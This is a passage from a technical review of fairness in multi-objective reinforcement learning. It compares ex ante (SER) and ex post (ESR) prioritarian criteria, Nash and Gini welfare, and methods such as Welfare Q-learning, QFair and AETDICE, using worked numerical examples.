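The advice can also mislead readers about what repetition achieves. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, recommend SER for a power plant with a yearly limit on pollution, and ESR for one that pays a fine for each day above a limit. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, explains that under a yearly limit, low-emission days compensate for high-emission days. But a yearly limit applies to what the plant actually emits in the year. A plant whose expected emissions equal the limit will break it in roughly half of all years. Strictly, then, the plant should use ESR and treat each year as one run. SER is a convenient approximation if daily emissions are nearly independent and the plant leaves itself some margin.

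When the same people return every day, a designer can treat each day as a run or the whole series as one long run. This choice determines which inequalities affect the ex post score. Suppose the agent has one indivisible benefit to give each day, and its record resets to zero every morning. Helping Ann or Bob scores 1 either way, so an ESR agent could help Ann every day for a year. Each day's choice is optimal, yet Bob ends the year with nothing. SER would score this policy lower than one that helps them equally often, because Bob's expectation is zero, and so would ESR applied to the whole year.

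Choosing the length of a run is therefore partly a moral choice, because priority might apply to how people fare in a day, in a run or over their whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the usual practice of defining prioritarianism in terms of lifetime well-being. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) devotes a chapter to defending the lifetime view against views that apply priority to moments or longer stages of life.

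Andrić and Herlitz argue against shorter periods in *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value*. If a benefit matters more when its recipient is worse off at the time, someone who delays gratification can make the outcome worse, even if she gains overall and nobody else loses. Suppose Alice can have 1 today and 1 tomorrow, or 0.3 today and 1.8 tomorrow, and her life goes better the more she has in total. The second option gives her a higher total, 2.1 instead of 2, but a lower sum of the square roots of her daily amounts, 1.89 instead of 2. A designer who applies the welfare function at every step has to accept this result or show that having only 0.3 today is bad for Alice in a way that the total doesn't reflect.

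If the designer takes whole lives as the period, the two rules often agree even when the policy is run only once. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a lifetime total of 100 before they toss a coin once for one more unit. The ex ante and ex post scores then differ by only 0.00006, because one unit is small compared with 100. The gap is still large for choices that can change a whole life, such as who gets a kidney.

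Taking turns also closes the gap, without any randomness. With an even number of turns, Ann and Bob each get exactly half, so the ex post score is 1.414, the same as the ex ante score. Two turns are enough, while coin tosses only approach this score after hundreds of rounds. The agent needs only a clock or a record of who went last. If the number of turns is odd or the series might stop early, whoever goes first has an advantage, and a coin toss can fairly decide who that is. Taking turns doesn't help if there is only one kidney or if a new pair arrives each time.

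A lifetime view leaves out inequality at particular times. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, discusses the objection that two people may lead equally good lives overall even though, at any given time, one is much better off than the other. This happens when Ann and Bob take turns, because one of them has everything in each round. If the agent scores each round separately, taking turns averages 1, no better than always helping Ann, and dividing the hour is best at 1.265. If the agent scores the whole run, taking turns is better, with 1.414 against 1.265 for dividing the hour.

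Intermediate periods are also possible. In the scheme of Alamdari and colleagues, a designer who checks the totals after every second turn will find them equal each time, but one who checks after every turn will find Ann ahead half the time. Kumar and Yeoh propose a fading record, which sets a period without a sharp boundary. None of these periods is right for every benefit, because some benefits last for years and others for hours.

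### Three workers and three toxic tasks

A single problem can also span several periods. In the roster example from Mertens and colleagues, a company assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise, and it can't fall below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are as follows.

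| Worker | Skill | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Toxic substances can do harm on three timescales. A high dose in one day causes acute harm, a high total over a month causes sub-acute harm, and high average exposure over many months causes chronic harm. Mertens and colleagues match acute harm to step-by-step scoring, sub-acute harm to ESR and chronic harm to SER. Each worker adds nearly 1 to the score when the dose is far below a threshold, one half at the threshold and nearly 0 far above it. The threshold is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. A fourth agent maximises the product of all three scores.

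They used a different learning algorithm for each objective, with three random seeds, and found these policies:

| Objective | Policy learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Mostly keeps workers on tasks that suit their skill | Little switching, and no attention to monthly totals |
| ESR | Rotates all three workers | Everyone's monthly dose is around 400, with some days above the daily limit |
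| SER | Rotates workers 1 and 2 through the easier tasks | Workers 1 and 2 stay under 400, at the expense of worker 3 |
| All three combined | Some rotation, but usually gives worker 3 the most toxic task | Worker 3 fares even worse than under SER |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection, and might not realise this if it looked at only one timescale. Their figures show the shortage. The tasks have a combined toxicity of 105 a day, or 3,150 over the month. Worker 1 reaches a dose of 400 after handling 1,600 units of toxicity, worker 2 after 1,000 and worker 3 after 500, a total of 3,100. No roster can therefore keep all three at or below 400 on average.

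The contrast between SER and ESR is less convincing. The next table applies the published formulas to three fixed rosters. It again leaves out noise, which would change the scores but not their order. The last column replaces the S-shaped function with a true priority function, the negative square of the monthly dose, measured in hundreds. A score closer to zero is better.

| Roster | Monthly doses (workers 1, 2, 3) | Monthly score | Combined score | Priority score |
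|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 3 always does task 1, worker 1 task 2, worker 2 task 3 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 7.9 | −287 |
| Each worker does the task that matches their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 10.9 | −42 |
| Rotation that equalises the doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 | 5.2 | −50 |

Without noise, SER and ESR give the same monthly score. Both rank the roster that sacrifices worker 3 highest and equal doses lowest. Adding noise changes little because it largely averages out over 30 days. So the formula does not explain why the ESR agent learned to balance the doses while the SER agent did not. The learning algorithms may be responsible, and scoring every learned policy under every objective would help to check this. The combined score raises the same doubt, since it is higher for matching tasks to skill than for sacrificing worker 3.

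The sacrifice itself comes from the shape of the welfare function. Once a monthly dose is far above 400, the S-curve is nearly flat, so raising worker 3's dose from 1,000 to 1,680 barely changes its value. A priority function instead makes each further unit of harm count for more, which is why the first roster scores so badly in the last column. We can therefore learn little from the example about how prioritarian agents would behave under SER and ESR.

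It does show that different timescales can matter within one problem, and that a policy suited to one can do harm on another. Mertens and colleagues suggest that this is common. In radiotherapy, for example, each session must spare the healthy organs, while the total dose must be enough to kill the tumour. They also mention harm over about 90 days, which would cover three runs of the roster. That is too many runs for the result of one to describe the harm well, and too few for a long-run average to do so.

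How to combine the timescales remains unsolved. Mertens and colleagues propose learning the whole distribution of rewards and returns, but acknowledge that finding the best policy would still be difficult. Multiplying the three scores gives the agent a reason not to neglect any one timescale, but each score is a sum over workers, so the agent can neglect the same worker on all three. A prioritarian would instead add up each worker's harms across the timescales before applying the priority function. To do that, the company would have to decide how much harm in one day is as bad for a worker as a given risk of illness years later.

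## Which rule do fair learning algorithms follow, and what have tests shown?

Most researchers who train agents to treat people fairly use Nash welfare, which multiplies people's returns together, or the generalised Gini function, which adds them with the largest weight on the lowest return. They seldom maximise a sum of square roots. Whether the agent follows a prioritarian rule depends on the function and on the choice between SER and ESR.

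### Products, ranks and prioritarian sums

Some authors define Nash welfare as the product of people's returns, and others as the geometric mean, which for n people is the nth root of that product. When everyone's return is positive, both rank outcomes in the same order as the sum of the logarithms of people's returns, which is prioritarian. Under SER the agent applies the welfare function after taking expectations, so all three versions also rank policies in the same order. An agent that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns therefore follows the ex ante rule, with the logarithm as f.

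Mandal and Gan defend Nash welfare, the product of people's expected returns, with four axioms for ranking policies. They prove that only Nash welfare and its increasing transformations satisfy all four. Three axioms are fairly mild: Pareto optimality, continuity and indifference to who gets which return. The fourth is more demanding, and implies that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's expected returns under the two. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Bob expected returns of (4, 1) and another gives them (1, 3). The first policy has both the higher product and the higher sum of square roots. If we measure Bob's returns in units a hundredth of the size, the figures become (4, 100) and (1, 300). The first policy still has the higher product, but the second now has the higher sum of square roots, by 18.3 to 12.

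This property is convenient for designers, who may not know how to put people's rewards on a common scale. In a test by Fan and colleagues, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, an agent with fixed weights turned to swords and neglected gems, while a Nash agent kept roughly the same mix. But a prioritarian has reason to be wary of this property, because Parfit's figures can show who is worse off only if their units mean the same for everyone. With the logarithm, a 10 per cent rise counts the same whether a person has little or much.

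The three versions of Nash welfare give different results under ESR. Suppose one gamble gives Ann and Bob either 4 each or 1 each, with equal probability, and another gives 4 to one of them and 1 to the other. Each person has an equal chance of getting 4 or 1 in both gambles. The table gives ESR scores, using Gini weights of 0.8 for the lower return and 0.2 for the higher.

| Option | Sum of logarithms | Geometric mean | Product | Gini |
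|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) or (1, 1) | 1.39 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| (4, 1) or (1, 4) | 1.39 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| (2.2, 2.2) for certain | 1.58 | 2.2 | 4.84 | 2.2 |

The ex post rule requires a function to ignore whether people's fates are linked, and only the sum of logarithms does. The other three functions rank the linked gamble first. The product also rewards shared risk, because multiplying two equal returns gives a square, and squaring is convex. It scores the linked gamble, in which each person expects 2.5, at 8.5, and a certain 2.9 each at 8.41. The product therefore accepts a lower expected return along with more risk, whereas the ex post rule can give up expected well-being to reduce risk.

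The Gini function is not a prioritarian sum under either criterion, because it weights people by rank, not by their absolute level. With these weights, a unit for Ann counts four times as much as a unit for Bob if she is slightly behind him, and a quarter as much if she is slightly ahead. If only one person is affected, or everyone always has the same return, the function is linear, so SER and ESR agree. A Gini agent would therefore accept Alice's gamble between 1.6 and 0.5 under either criterion.

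### Must every run be fair?

Fan and colleagues chose ESR to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is unfair in every run and balances out only on average. Their example is like the choice between tossing a coin and dividing the hour, but with almost no waste. The coin has the higher geometric mean of expected returns, although the geometric mean of its actual returns is zero in every run.

Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*. They imagine power plants that must supply every district of a city each day, not just on average. They also describe a game in which two agents act together and receive a shared reward vector with one component per objective. If both choose action b, the reward is (5, 5). If both choose a, it is (1, 1). If one chooses a and the other b,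 one objective gets 11 and the other gets 0.

| Joint policy | SER, product | ESR, product | SER, square roots | ESR, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose b | 25 | 25 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Even chance of (11, 0) or (0, 11) | 30.25 | 0 | 4.69 | 3.32 |

The criteria also conflict with a prioritarian sum, though less sharply. The gamble requires the two agents to share a coin. If each tosses its own coin with the same odds, their best choice under SER is b nine times in ten. Each then has an expected return of 5.05, and the product is only 25.5.

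In another of their examples, a small gain in one expected return can be enough for an SER agent to choose a gamble with unequal outcomes. With one choice of numbers, a sure option gives (10, 10), and a gamble gives (0, 20) or (20, 1). The gamble raises one expected return from 10 to 10.5 and leaves the other unchanged, so an SER agent prefers it, by 105 to 100. An ESR agent prefers the sure option, by 100 to 10.

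Chouaki and colleagues call the equal policies fairer because they are fair in each run and therefore also on average. This argument works when equal shares are available. If the agent has one indivisible good, an ESR agent with a prioritarian sum may always give it to Ann, which is unfair to Bob in every run and on average. The product is even worse, because it scores zero whether the agent gives the good to Ann, tosses a coin or throws the good away. The power plant example supports ESR better, because extra electricity on Tuesday doesn't make up for a blackout on Monday.

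Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear, and that a fair agent must maximise the welfare of expected returns (SER). But non-linearity only explains why the two criteria differ and gives no reason to prefer either. A better defence of SER would appeal to Diamond's judgement about lotteries or to ex ante Pareto.

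### A proof about the wrong criterion

Siddique and colleagues prove that the best action can depend on what people have already received. In their example, Ann and Bob have running totals of (10, 2), and the agent can give one more unit to either. The Gini function is higher if Bob gets the unit, but it would be higher with Ann getting it if the totals were (2, 10). The proof applies the function to the totals of a single run, as ESR does. The next table shows what happens if half of all runs reach this choice with totals of (10, 2) and half with (2, 10).

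| Who gets the next unit | Expected totals | SER, Gini | ESR, Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has less | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Ann or Bob, by a fair toss | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Whoever has more | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 3.8 |

Under SER, the criterion they say fairness requires, even giving the unit to whoever already has more is as good as giving it to whoever has less. The example therefore doesn't show that an SER agent needs a record. An agent that can randomise doesn't need one, because a memoryless policy can match the expected returns that a policy with a record gives each person.

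The same gap affects the main theorem of Siddique and colleagues. Like Kim and colleagues, they reward each change in the welfare of the running totals, which maximises ESR. The theorem's equation is correct, but Siddique and colleagues then say that maximising ESR is equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns (SER). The table shows that it is not, because replacing the toss with help for whoever has less raises ESR by 0.3 and leaves SER unchanged.

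Earlier work by part of the same team contains a similar mixture. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also set out to maximise the Gini welfare of expected returns. They argue that both memory and randomisation can make a policy fairer. Their propositions state only that policies with memory can do at least as well as those without it, and stochastic policies at least as well as deterministic ones. This holds under either criterion, because an agent can ignore its memory or set its probabilities to 0 and 1. But memory doesn't help an SER agent that can randomise, and an ESR agent with a full record gains nothing from randomising.

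### What the agents learn to maximise

The criterion that a paper states can differ from the one its agents learn, and the tests may use yet another.

| Method | Welfare function | What training favours | What the tests score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare Q-learning (Fan and colleagues) | Nash | Past rewards plus expected future rewards | ESR |
| Reward-Aware Value Iteration (Peng and colleagues) | Nash and others | ESR | ESR |
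| Decentralised policy gradient (Chouaki and colleagues) | Nash, as a product | ESR | ESR |
| Fair deep Q-learning (Siddique and colleagues, 2025) | Gini | Expected rewards from the current step onwards | Gini welfare over the last 50 runs |
| QFair (Siddique and colleagues, 2026) | Gini | ESR | SER |

Welfare Q-learning adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. In this version, each entry is a vector with one component per person. The agent adds each action's vector of expected future rewards to the running totals of what people have actually received, then chooses the action whose sum has the highest welfare.

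This combination can lead the agent to the policies that Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Suppose that one action leads with equal probability to a state where Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 or to a state where Bob gets 1 and Ann gets 0, while another action gives both 0.4 for certain. The table records (0.5, 0.5) for the gamble, so the agent chooses it, although the geometric mean will be zero in either state.

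The table's estimates also leave out past rewards when they cover more than one step. Suppose Bob already has 10 and Ann has nothing, and a later choice will either give each of them 1 or give Ann 10 and Bob nothing more. Giving Ann 10 leads to better final totals, with a geometric mean of 10 rather than 3.3. But the geometric mean of that reward alone is zero, so the table's entries for earlier steps are calculated as if the agent will give each person 1. The agent may therefore never go to the place where it could help Ann most.

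Fan and colleagues give a proof that the table converges, but they don't claim that it leads to the best policy. The proof requires a small change in the estimates to have an even smaller effect on the next update. This condition fails when two actions are nearly tied. If their estimates are (1, 4.01) and (4, 1), the update uses the first. Lowering 4.01 to 3.99 makes it use the second, and the estimate for Ann jumps from 1 to 4.

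They tested the method in two grid worlds, one where a taxi serves several pairs of origins and destinations, and the one with gold, gems and swords. They trained the agent with a sum of logarithms and scored it by the geometric mean of each run's totals. This agent achieved the highest Nash welfare in both worlds. An agent that used the same table without running totals did worse. In the taxi world, a simple agent that switched to the next passenger route every 227 steps came close, because taking turns is a good policy there. The simple agent did less well when resources appeared at random places.

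The fair deep Q-learning methods estimate similar vectors with a neural network. The basic version chooses the action with the highest Gini welfare from the current step onwards, and another adds running totals to the state. To show why totals matter, Siddique, Li and Cao describe an agent that has already given (10, 0) and can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5). Adding (0, 10) is better because the resulting totals have a Gini score of 10, compared with 7 for adding (5, 5). But their published update formula gives the totals to the network without adding them to the returns that the Gini function scores. By that formula, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5, so the agent would still wrongly choose (5, 5). The code may handle this differently.

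A third version uses stochastic policies. Its formula multiplies each action's vector by the action's probability, takes the Gini welfare of each result and adds up these values. Multiplying every return by the same number multiplies Gini welfare by that number, so the total is a probability-weighted average of the actions' scores. The formula therefore does not score a policy higher for using chance to even out people's expected returns. A fair toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) scores 2.6, the same as either option alone, whereas the Gini welfare of the expected returns, (5, 5), is 5.

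Siddique, Li and Cao tested their methods on managing populations of sea otters and abalones, gathering three resources and advertising seven products. The methods had higher Gini scores than three existing ones in every task, and the stochastic version did best. Since its formula doesn't reward randomising, its advantage may come from better exploration or from sampling actions during the tests. None of the three existing methods was designed to maximise Gini welfare, so the comparison shows that aiming for it helps, but not that the new methods find the best SER policy.

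### Methods that train on realised totals

Peng and colleagues' method, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, applies backward induction to rounded running totals. Its guarantee covers welfare functions that are uniformly continuous, meaning that for any error ε there is a δ such that a combined change of less than δ in the totals changes welfare by less than ε. With T steps and d people, rounding to a grid with spacing δ/(Td) is enough to find a policy within ε of the best. The bound on the running time grows with (dT²/δ)^d.

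The bound depends on the priority function. For the logarithm of v + 1, δ shrinks in proportion to ε, so halving the permitted error for two people multiplies the bound by 4. For the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, δ shrinks in proportion to ε², so the same change multiplies the bound by 16.

Peng and colleagues compared their method with others in a taxi world. Each queue of passengers counts as a person, and each run lasts 100 steps. The table shows the average geometric mean of the totals.

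| Queues | Reward-Aware Value Iteration | Switching between single-queue policies | Welfare Q-learning | Fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

The method did not always score highest. When the aim was to maximise the lowest total for two queues, it reached 3.00, while switching between policies reached 4.07. An optimal policy would have reached at least 4.07, so the approximation seems to have been too coarse. The tests used a grid spacing of 1, much wider than the guarantee requires. For Nash welfare, the tests also used the logarithm of v + 0.00000001 as the training objective, which is so steep near zero that the guarantee has little practical value there.

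Training on logarithms and scoring by the geometric mean caused no conflict in these tests because the environments were deterministic, but it could in a random environment. Suppose a gamble gives (4, 4) with a probability of 0.8 and (0, 4) otherwise, and the alternative is (1, 1) for certain. The gamble scores higher by the geometric mean (3.2 to 1), but the certain option scores higher by the logarithms (0 to −1.19) because they penalise a total of zero so heavily.

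For the same reason, the taxi results provide little evidence for choosing between SER and ESR, which differ only when people's totals depend on chance.

Peng and colleagues point out that a high SER score does not, in general, guarantee a high ESR score. This is also true of prioritarian sums. If Ann and Bob each have a one-in-a-million chance of a million units, the sum of square roots is 2 under SER and 0.002 under ESR. For any concave welfare function, a policy's SER score is at least as high as its ESR score, so a high ESR score does guarantee a high SER score, though another policy may score higher under SER. The plain product lacks this guarantee because it is not concave when several people's returns can change at once. For example, the gamble between (4, 4) and (1, 1) scores 8.5 under ESR but only 6.25 under SER.

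Chouaki and colleagues use the plain product. In their method, several agents learn separate policies but share a reward vector, whose components represent the people or goals that deserve fair treatment. Each agent observes its own surroundings and the team's running totals. After a run, it adjusts its policy according to the welfare of the final totals, so it trains directly on ESR. A deployed agent may not know what its teammates have delivered, so in another version it adds up its own deliveries and those that nearby teammates have reported.

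In tests of the method, agents delivered supplies to different types of household. With two agents, two types and four deliveries, the agents came close to the highest possible score of 4, which comes from two deliveries to each type. With three agents, three types and nine deliveries, equal shares score 27 and the next-best division, (4, 3, 2), scores 24. The agents averaged about 25.

Chouaki and colleagues infer that the agents learned to divide the deliveries equally, but the average score doesn't establish that they did so in every run. The average would also be 25 if a third of the runs ended in equal shares and the rest in (4, 3, 2). So at least a third of the runs must have ended in equal shares, and probably more, since the reported scores are discounted.

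The version that relied on messages from teammates scored lower than the one with the true totals, but higher than one with no record. This fits the argument that an ESR agent needs to know what people have received. A more complex method, which predicts the whole distribution of returns, learned fastest when a single controller ran all the agents but failed to improve when each agent learned separately.

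These tests can't show whether ESR is fairer than SER, because none of the competing agents maximised the welfare of expected returns. Also, with nine deliveries to share, no policy can score above 27 under either criterion, so always giving three to each type is best under both. A better test would include a case like the matrix game, where the two criteria favour different policies.

### Trained one way and scored the other

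QFair adjusts an existing agent without retraining it. Siddique and colleagues start with a policy that maximises the plain total of rewards. They train a second network to estimate how much each action will add to the Gini welfare of realised totals. At deployment, they multiply each action's original probability by e^(λq) and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here q is the rescaled estimate for that action, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment.

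For example, suppose the original policy chooses one action with probability 0.9 and a fairer one with probability 0.1, and their rescaled estimates are −1 and 1. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45. If the original probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001, the fairer action still has a probability below 0.001. An action the original policy never takes still has probability zero. The network also estimates what will happen if the agent goes back to roughly its original policy afterwards, so the adjustment improves the policy by a single step and does not search for the best fair policy.

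The network trains on ESR, but the tests measure SER, because they average the return vectors over 100 runs before applying the Gini function. The Gini function is concave, so raising the ESR score also raises a lower limit on the SER score. But the SER score doesn't show whether people did well in individual runs, as the table with totals of (10, 2) and (2, 10) illustrates. The return vectors from the same 100 runs would be enough to calculate both scores.

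In the task with otters and abalones, the adjusted agents produced the most even populations and the highest minimum population of all the agents tested. In the two tasks with more resources, the adjustment helped the worst-performing resource much less. The next table gives average results for agents based on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| Task | Agent | Total | Lowest component | Highest component |
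|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting four crops | Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Harvesting four crops | With QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Harvesting four crops | Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52.1 | 203 |
| Collecting three resources | Original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Collecting three resources | With QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Collecting three resources | Trained on Gini welfare | 280 | 57.1 | 146 |

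If each crop stood for a person, the worst-off would still have almost nothing after the adjustment, and the gains would go mainly to those in the middle. A rough calculation from the averages for the four crops gives a sum of square roots of about 27 for the original agent, between 36 and 40 with QFair, and about 42 for the agent trained on Gini welfare. A prioritarian who ranks outcomes by this sum would therefore prefer full retraining here, even though it lowers the total by 40 per cent compared with QFair.

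Retraining on Gini welfare did not always work better than adjusting a trained agent with QFair. With another algorithm, A2C, the retrained agent still gathered almost nothing but its main crop, while the QFair agent spread its harvest more evenly. Part of QFair's improvement may also be unrelated to fairness. The original PPO agent was trained to maximise the total harvest, but the adjusted agent gathered about 15 per cent more, so the original had not learned its task very well.

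## Can one policy satisfy both rules?

Sometimes a single policy is best under both rules. For example, this happens when dividing an hour between Ann and Bob wastes either very little time or a great deal. When the waste is in between, no policy is best under both, so the designer has to choose one rule or combine them.

By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule that gives priority to the worse off, including a combination, must violate either expected utility theory for society or ex ante Pareto. A combination could still be worth having if its violations were milder. Three earlier cases are a good test: Diamond's choice between a toss and an outright award, Alice's gamble, and Benjamin's request for a second toss.

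### A weighted average of the two scores

The simplest combination gives weight δ to the ex ante score and 1 − δ to the ex post score:

δ · Σᵢ f(E[vᵢ]) + (1 − δ) · E[Σᵢ f(vᵢ)].

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, uses an average of this form to describe a person who dislikes inequality. In his example, one of two brothers finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can go secretly and feel guilty, or toss a coin with his brother and feel envious if he loses. Saito's utility function is the person's own payoff minus a penalty for being ahead of others and another for being behind. Saito applies it once to expected payoffs and once to actual payoffs, then averages the results.

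Saito cites an experiment in which 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let chance decide with equal odds. A quarter let chance decide. In his model, with penalties that economists often assume (1 for each unit behind and 0.6 for each unit ahead), people share their chances equally only if they care far more about equal chances than about equal results (δ of at least 0.875).

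Saito extends the model to other concave welfare functions, but only if moving everyone part of the way towards a common level changes welfare in proportion. A sum of square roots fails this condition. Moving two people from 0 to 1 raises the sum to 2, so moving them halfway should raise it to 1, but it raises it to 1.414. His axioms therefore don't support a prioritarian average, though a designer could still use one.

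With the square root, giving the good to Ann or to Bob scores 1 at every weight δ, and a fair coin toss between them scores 1 + 0.414δ. Mixing two equally good options therefore produces a better one whenever δ is above 0, which violates independence.

The average also violates ex ante Pareto whenever δ is below 1, because Gustafsson's argument against the ex post rule also applies to it. An even gamble that is as good as a certain 1 ex ante is still worse ex post, so its average is lower, and it stays lower if the gamble's better result improves slightly. With δ = 0.5, an agent following the rule would accept Alice's even chance of 1.6 or 0.5 but refuse an even chance of 1.55 or 0.5, which has an expectation of 1.025.

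The next table shows how the violations change with δ. The last column is for the naive planner who starts with 100 units and can give up one unit for each further toss.

| Weight on the ex ante score (δ) | A toss beats giving Ann 1 if the winner gets more than | A certain 1 beats an even chance of 0 or x if x is below | Units left when the naive planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100 |
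| 0.1 | 0.92 | 3.69 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2 |

Where the second column is below 1, the agent accepts some tosses that make the result worse whichever way the coin lands. Where the third is above 2, it refuses some gambles that would raise Alice's expectation. Mongin and Pivato report Fleurbaey's warning that weighted averages may have both drawbacks, and the prioritarian average has both at every intermediate weight. The violations are milder than under the pure rules, except in the last column, where a weight of only 0.1 on the ex ante score wastes 88 of the 100 units.

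An intermediate weight doesn't always lead to an intermediate policy, either. When dividing the hour gives Ann and Bob 0.4 each, the agent always divides it if δ is below about 0.63 and always tosses if δ is above about 0.65. It mixes the two only between those values.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) combine the two concerns differently, in a rule that Mongin and Pivato illustrate with numbers. The planner draws up several sets of weights. Each set gives a weight to every combination of person and coin result, and its weights add up to 1. A policy's score is its lowest weighted average across the sets. With four suitable sets, giving the good to Ann scores 0.3, a toss scores 0.4, and a certain half for each person scores 0.5. The rule therefore ranks the toss above giving the good to Ann, as Diamond does, but ranks equal shares higher still.

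If Ann and Bob win or lose together, these weights again give a score of 0.5, so the rule doesn't penalize risks that everyone shares. If both faced Alice's gamble on a single toss, the rule would favor accepting it. But it ranks a certain 0.45 each above the separate chances in Diamond's toss, which give each person an expectation of 0.5. If Benjamin's mother applied the rule afresh, she would also grant his request. The rule isn't a prioritarian sum, since it distinguishes between linked and opposed fates.

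Mongin and Pivato also describe a more general compromise by Gajdos and Maurin (2004), which weakens the Pareto principle so that society has to follow a unanimous preference only if people agree both before and after the uncertainty resolves. This doesn't constrain Alice's case, because she would regret the gamble if it went badly.

### The ex ante rule as a tie-breaker

A designer who mainly wants to meet Diamond's objection could rank policies by the ex post rule and use the ex ante rule only to break ties. Giving the good to Ann and tossing a coin both score 1 ex post, so the tie-breaker selects the toss. The agent never gives up ex post value for a better ex ante score, and it never chooses a policy whose result is worse than an alternative's in every state.

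The tie-breaker can also prevent some losses in expectation. With the square root, (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) are tied ex post, and the tie-breaker selects the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), which gives each person an expectation of 5 instead of a certain 4. But it doesn't help with Alice's gamble, because the options there aren't tied.

Benjamin gets his second toss, and a third, because the ex post scores tie again each time the coin lands. The planner would keep tossing forever only if delay did no harm, because any loss from another toss breaks the tie. For example, if each further toss uses up one unit, the planner gives all 100 to the first winner.

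The more serious difficulty is that exact ties are rare. If Ann would get 1 from the good and Bob 0.999, the agent always helps Ann, and Bob's chance drops from a half to zero because of a difference no one would notice. A learning agent might not recognise a tie even in a symmetrical case, because its estimates of the two values will almost never be equal.

The designer could therefore set a tolerance and let the agent maximise the ex ante score among policies that come within, say, 0.02 of the best ex post score. Suppose Ann would get 1 and Bob 0.9. Each percentage point of probability given to Bob lowers the ex post score by about 0.0005, so the agent can give him a chance of up to 39 per cent.

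An agent that used the weighted average with δ at about 0.30 would choose the same lottery. In general, maximising one score subject to a limit on the other amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the two, with a weight that depends on the problem. The tolerance therefore has the same difficulties as the average, although it does cap the loss. The cap holds only if the agent applies the tolerance once to the whole run. An agent that applies it again after every toss can lose up to 0.02 each time.

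### Applying a curve before and after averaging

Kim and colleagues propose a family of objectives that includes both criteria:

G(E[F(R)]).

F transforms the return vector R of each run, the expectation averages the results over runs, and G combines the averages into one score. If F leaves returns unchanged and G is concave, the objective is SER. If G adds up its inputs, the objective is ESR. If both F and G are curved, it is neither. The family also includes the weighted average, because F can output each person's return together with the sum of f over people, and G can then weight the two parts.

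For an intermediate case, let F raise each person's well-being to the power ¾, and let G raise each average to the power ⅔ and add up the results. When nothing depends on chance, this amounts to adding up the square roots of people's well-being. In Diamond's case, the toss scores 1.260 and the outright award 1. Dividing the hour so that each person gets 0.4 scores 1.265, slightly more than the toss. Alice's gamble between 1.6 and 0.5 scores better than declining it, but the one between 1.55 and 0.5 scores worse. After the coin lands, another toss still scores 1.260 against 1 for handing over the good, so a naive planner wants to toss again.

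Other curves give the same pattern. With one person, an increasing G doesn't affect the ranking, so the rule ranks gambles as an ex post rule with priority function F would. The rule therefore violates ex ante Pareto whenever F is strictly concave. With two people, a strictly concave G makes a coin toss between two equally good awards better than either award, which violates independence.

On one interpretation, the rule doesn't violate ex ante Pareto. If F matches people's own attitudes to risk, then E[F(v)] measures how good a prospect is for the person who faces it, and the rule is an ex ante rule that respects people's caution.

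Kim and colleagues designed their method, AETDICE, to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. It works as follows.

1. Augment the recorded states and rewards as for ESR, but keep the components of F(R) separate.
2. Look for the occupancy measure that maximises G, as for SER, minus a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the data.
3. Learn a weight for each component and a value for each state. Together these show how much more often the best policy would take each recorded action than the data does.
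4. Train the agent to imitate the recorded actions in those proportions.

By Jensen's inequality, applying G to the average of a small sample would give a biased estimate, so the method treats the expected values as separate variables. The penalty has to be unusually weak because the recorded runs come from policies with quite different aims.

In one experiment, a taxi had 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The agent trained on ESR served both groups in every run, while the agent trained on SER served one randomly chosen group per run. Agents trained on intermediate objectives moved from the first pattern to the second as the designers shifted the curvature from F to G. Another experiment used a maze with three goals, where the agent earned more the longer it stayed near each one. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

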